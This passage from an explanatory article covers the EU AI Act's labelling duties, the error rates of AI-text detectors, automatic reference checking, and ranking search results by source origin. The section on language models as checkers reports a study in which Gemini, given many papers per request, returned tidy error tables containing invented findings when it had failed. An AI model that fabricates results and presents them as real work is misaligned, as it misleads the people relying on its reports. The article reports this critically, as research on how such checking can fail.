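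These obligations apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary and suggests practical ways to meet the obligations. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act. According to the law firm COBALT, it entered into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the Article 50 obligations still apply from 2 August. The Commission's original proposal gave providers of systems already on the market several more months to add machine-readable marks, so that duty may start later for older chatbots than for new ones.

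The law probably would not have helped the museum's visitor much. A hobbyist who runs the attractions page has no duty to disclose anything, because the Act does not count personal, non-professional users as deployers. A museum's founding date may not be a matter of public interest either. The chatbot's mark might survive if the hobbyist pasted in a long answer, but not if they copied only the date. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that laws relying on text watermarks or later detection will be adequate, because people can easily get around watermarks.

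### Why detectors are better at counting than accusing

An AI-text detector can only estimate the origin of an unlabeled text. Detectors can measure the machine-written share of a large collection quite well even when they misjudge many individual pages, because researchers who know how often a detector errs in each direction can correct for the expected errors, as described earlier. Those error rates don't show which pages the detector misjudged.

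Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. Researchers run it on 10,000 pages from official sites, where 2% of pages are machine-written, and on 10,000 pages from commercial sites, where 30% are.

| | Official sites | Commercial sites |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages | 200 | 3,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 2,700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 196 | 140 |
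| Share of flagged pages written by people | 52% | 5% |
| Share estimated after correction | 2% | 30% |

The corrected estimates are right for both collections. But a flag on an official page is more likely to be wrong than right, while a flag on a commercial page is right about 95% of the time. Someone who sees only the flag cannot tell how reliable it is.

A better detector raises far fewer false alarms. Pangram's commercial version wrongly flagged only two of 20,100 old pages in the test by Visokay and colleagues. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of the official pages, and nearly every flag would be correct. The rate may not hold for new writing by people who have picked up a chatbot's style, or for text that a person and a model wrote together. Dolezal and colleagues consider detection reliable for now, but impossible in some cases, such as very short texts.

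Detectors are therefore most useful for choosing what to read first, which is how Wiki Education used one.

### Checking references automatically

Software is much faster than people at checking whether a cited work exists. Publishers already look up references in Crossref, the register of DOIs, to add links. Companies such as Grounded AI sell more thorough checks. A reference validator splits each reference into its title, authors, journal, year and identifier, then searches one or more databases for the work and compares these fields with the records it finds.

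Comparing every field of a reference matters because a title search alone would miss invented authors listed under a real title, and a DOI search alone would miss an invented title paired with a real article's DOI.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, moderators and journals let most ghost references through. A strict validator, however, would delay many honest authors. Even after cleaning their data, the researchers found no match in two large databases for 1.54% of references. If such references were spread evenly, 46% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one. Most of these references would be to real but poorly indexed works.

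A validator that also searches Google Scholar to reduce these false alarms should not accept a citation-only entry as proof that the cited work exists, because such entries come from reference lists like the one being checked.

A validator can instead require evidence from someone who has the work, such as a DOI record from the publisher, a table of contents from the journal or confirmation from a library that holds a copy. References without such evidence should go into a third category, "unresolved", and the author can then supply the title page or a link. That is easy for an author who has read the work but harder for a reader checking an old reference whose author has died, and some real books and local reports will remain unresolved.

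Even a perfect validator cannot tell whether the work supports the claim, because that requires reading it.

### Asking language models to find errors

Language models can read documents far faster than people, but a small test from September 2026 shows one way that using them to check documents can go wrong. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 errors in 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine. Each paper received one misspelling, one reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and one absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then gave the free version of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro web links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors.

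| Papers per request | Papers | Planted errors | Errors found | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 50% (19% to 81%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 | 60% (42% to 75%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 | 2.8% (1.1% to 6.9%) |

In the last group, the model returned neat tables of errors, with page numbers and explanations, instead of reporting that it had failed. The tables included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the papers. Someone reading only the tables could not have distinguished these invented entries from the genuine findings.

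The number of papers per request is unlikely to fully explain this result, which Parekh and colleagues describe as a collapse under larger workloads. The batch of seven papers had a success rate of 71%, and one more paper should not reduce that to almost nothing. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have failed to open the links, and their design cannot distinguish this from overload. In either case, the model invented results, which was worse than reporting a failure.

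In the first two groups, the model found nine of the 12 absurd phrases and six of the 12 errors of each of the other types. This difference could easily be due to chance. The results also give little idea of how well the model would detect a wrong founding date, because a reversed claim usually contradicts the rest of the paper, while a wrong date may not contradict anything.

The study tested one model once at each workload, and newer models may do better. But models also missed many errors in earlier tests. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which no model found more than 21.1% of the serious known errors in 83 published papers. In another 2025 test, the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents.

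If a model's output places a phrase on page 4, ordinary software can search that page for it. This would have rejected the squirrel and the toaster at once, but it would not have found the 140 errors that the model missed. To estimate how many errors a checker misses, a publisher can regularly plant some and count how many it finds. If it finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, its success rate on the planted errors is 60%, so the documents probably contain about 30 / 0.6, or 50, real errors. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, as absurd phrases probably are.

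### Ranking pages by where they came from

Search engines could make independent evidence easier to find by showing fewer pages that repeat each other. Dolezal and colleagues propose that search engines should favor results that differ in meaning and pages verified as human-written, but they did not test either idea.

Rewarding variety is an old technique. One common method, maximal marginal relevance, chooses results one at a time and subtracts points from pages that resemble those already chosen:

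score = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × highest similarity to a page already chosen

The weights are adjustable. Suppose the attractions page comes first, and the next candidates are a close rewrite (relevance 0.88, similarity 0.9) and a transcript of the minute book (relevance 0.75, similarity 0.3). The rewrite scores about 0.35 and the transcript about 0.44, so the transcript comes second. If a chatbot had changed the rewrite's wording enough to lower its similarity to 0.4, the rewrite would score about 0.50 and come second instead.

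Similar wording is therefore a poor test of whether sources share an origin. Chatbots can word one claim in a hundred ways, and two clerks who recorded the same event separately may use almost the same words. Rewarding human authorship would favour the historian's mistaken guidebook over the curator's carefully checked leaflet.

A search engine could instead try to group pages by their source and count each group once. The clues would include links, capture dates and shared mistakes, which scholars also use to sort manuscripts. Two sites that give the right date may have found it separately, but two that give the same unusual wrong date probably have a common source. Such a system would also group pages whose owners had never seen each other's work but had asked the same chatbot.

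In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava tested this principle by using shared errors to estimate which online bookshops had copied their listings from others. When they gave copied listings less weight, they identified books' authors more accurately than a simple majority vote did. But book listings are much tidier than web pages, and many shops list the same book, so the method has plenty of listings to compare. An obscure museum may be covered by only three web pages, too few to show a pattern of shared mistakes. No one seems to have published a test of ranking by distinct origin on a large search engine with machine-written pages in its index.
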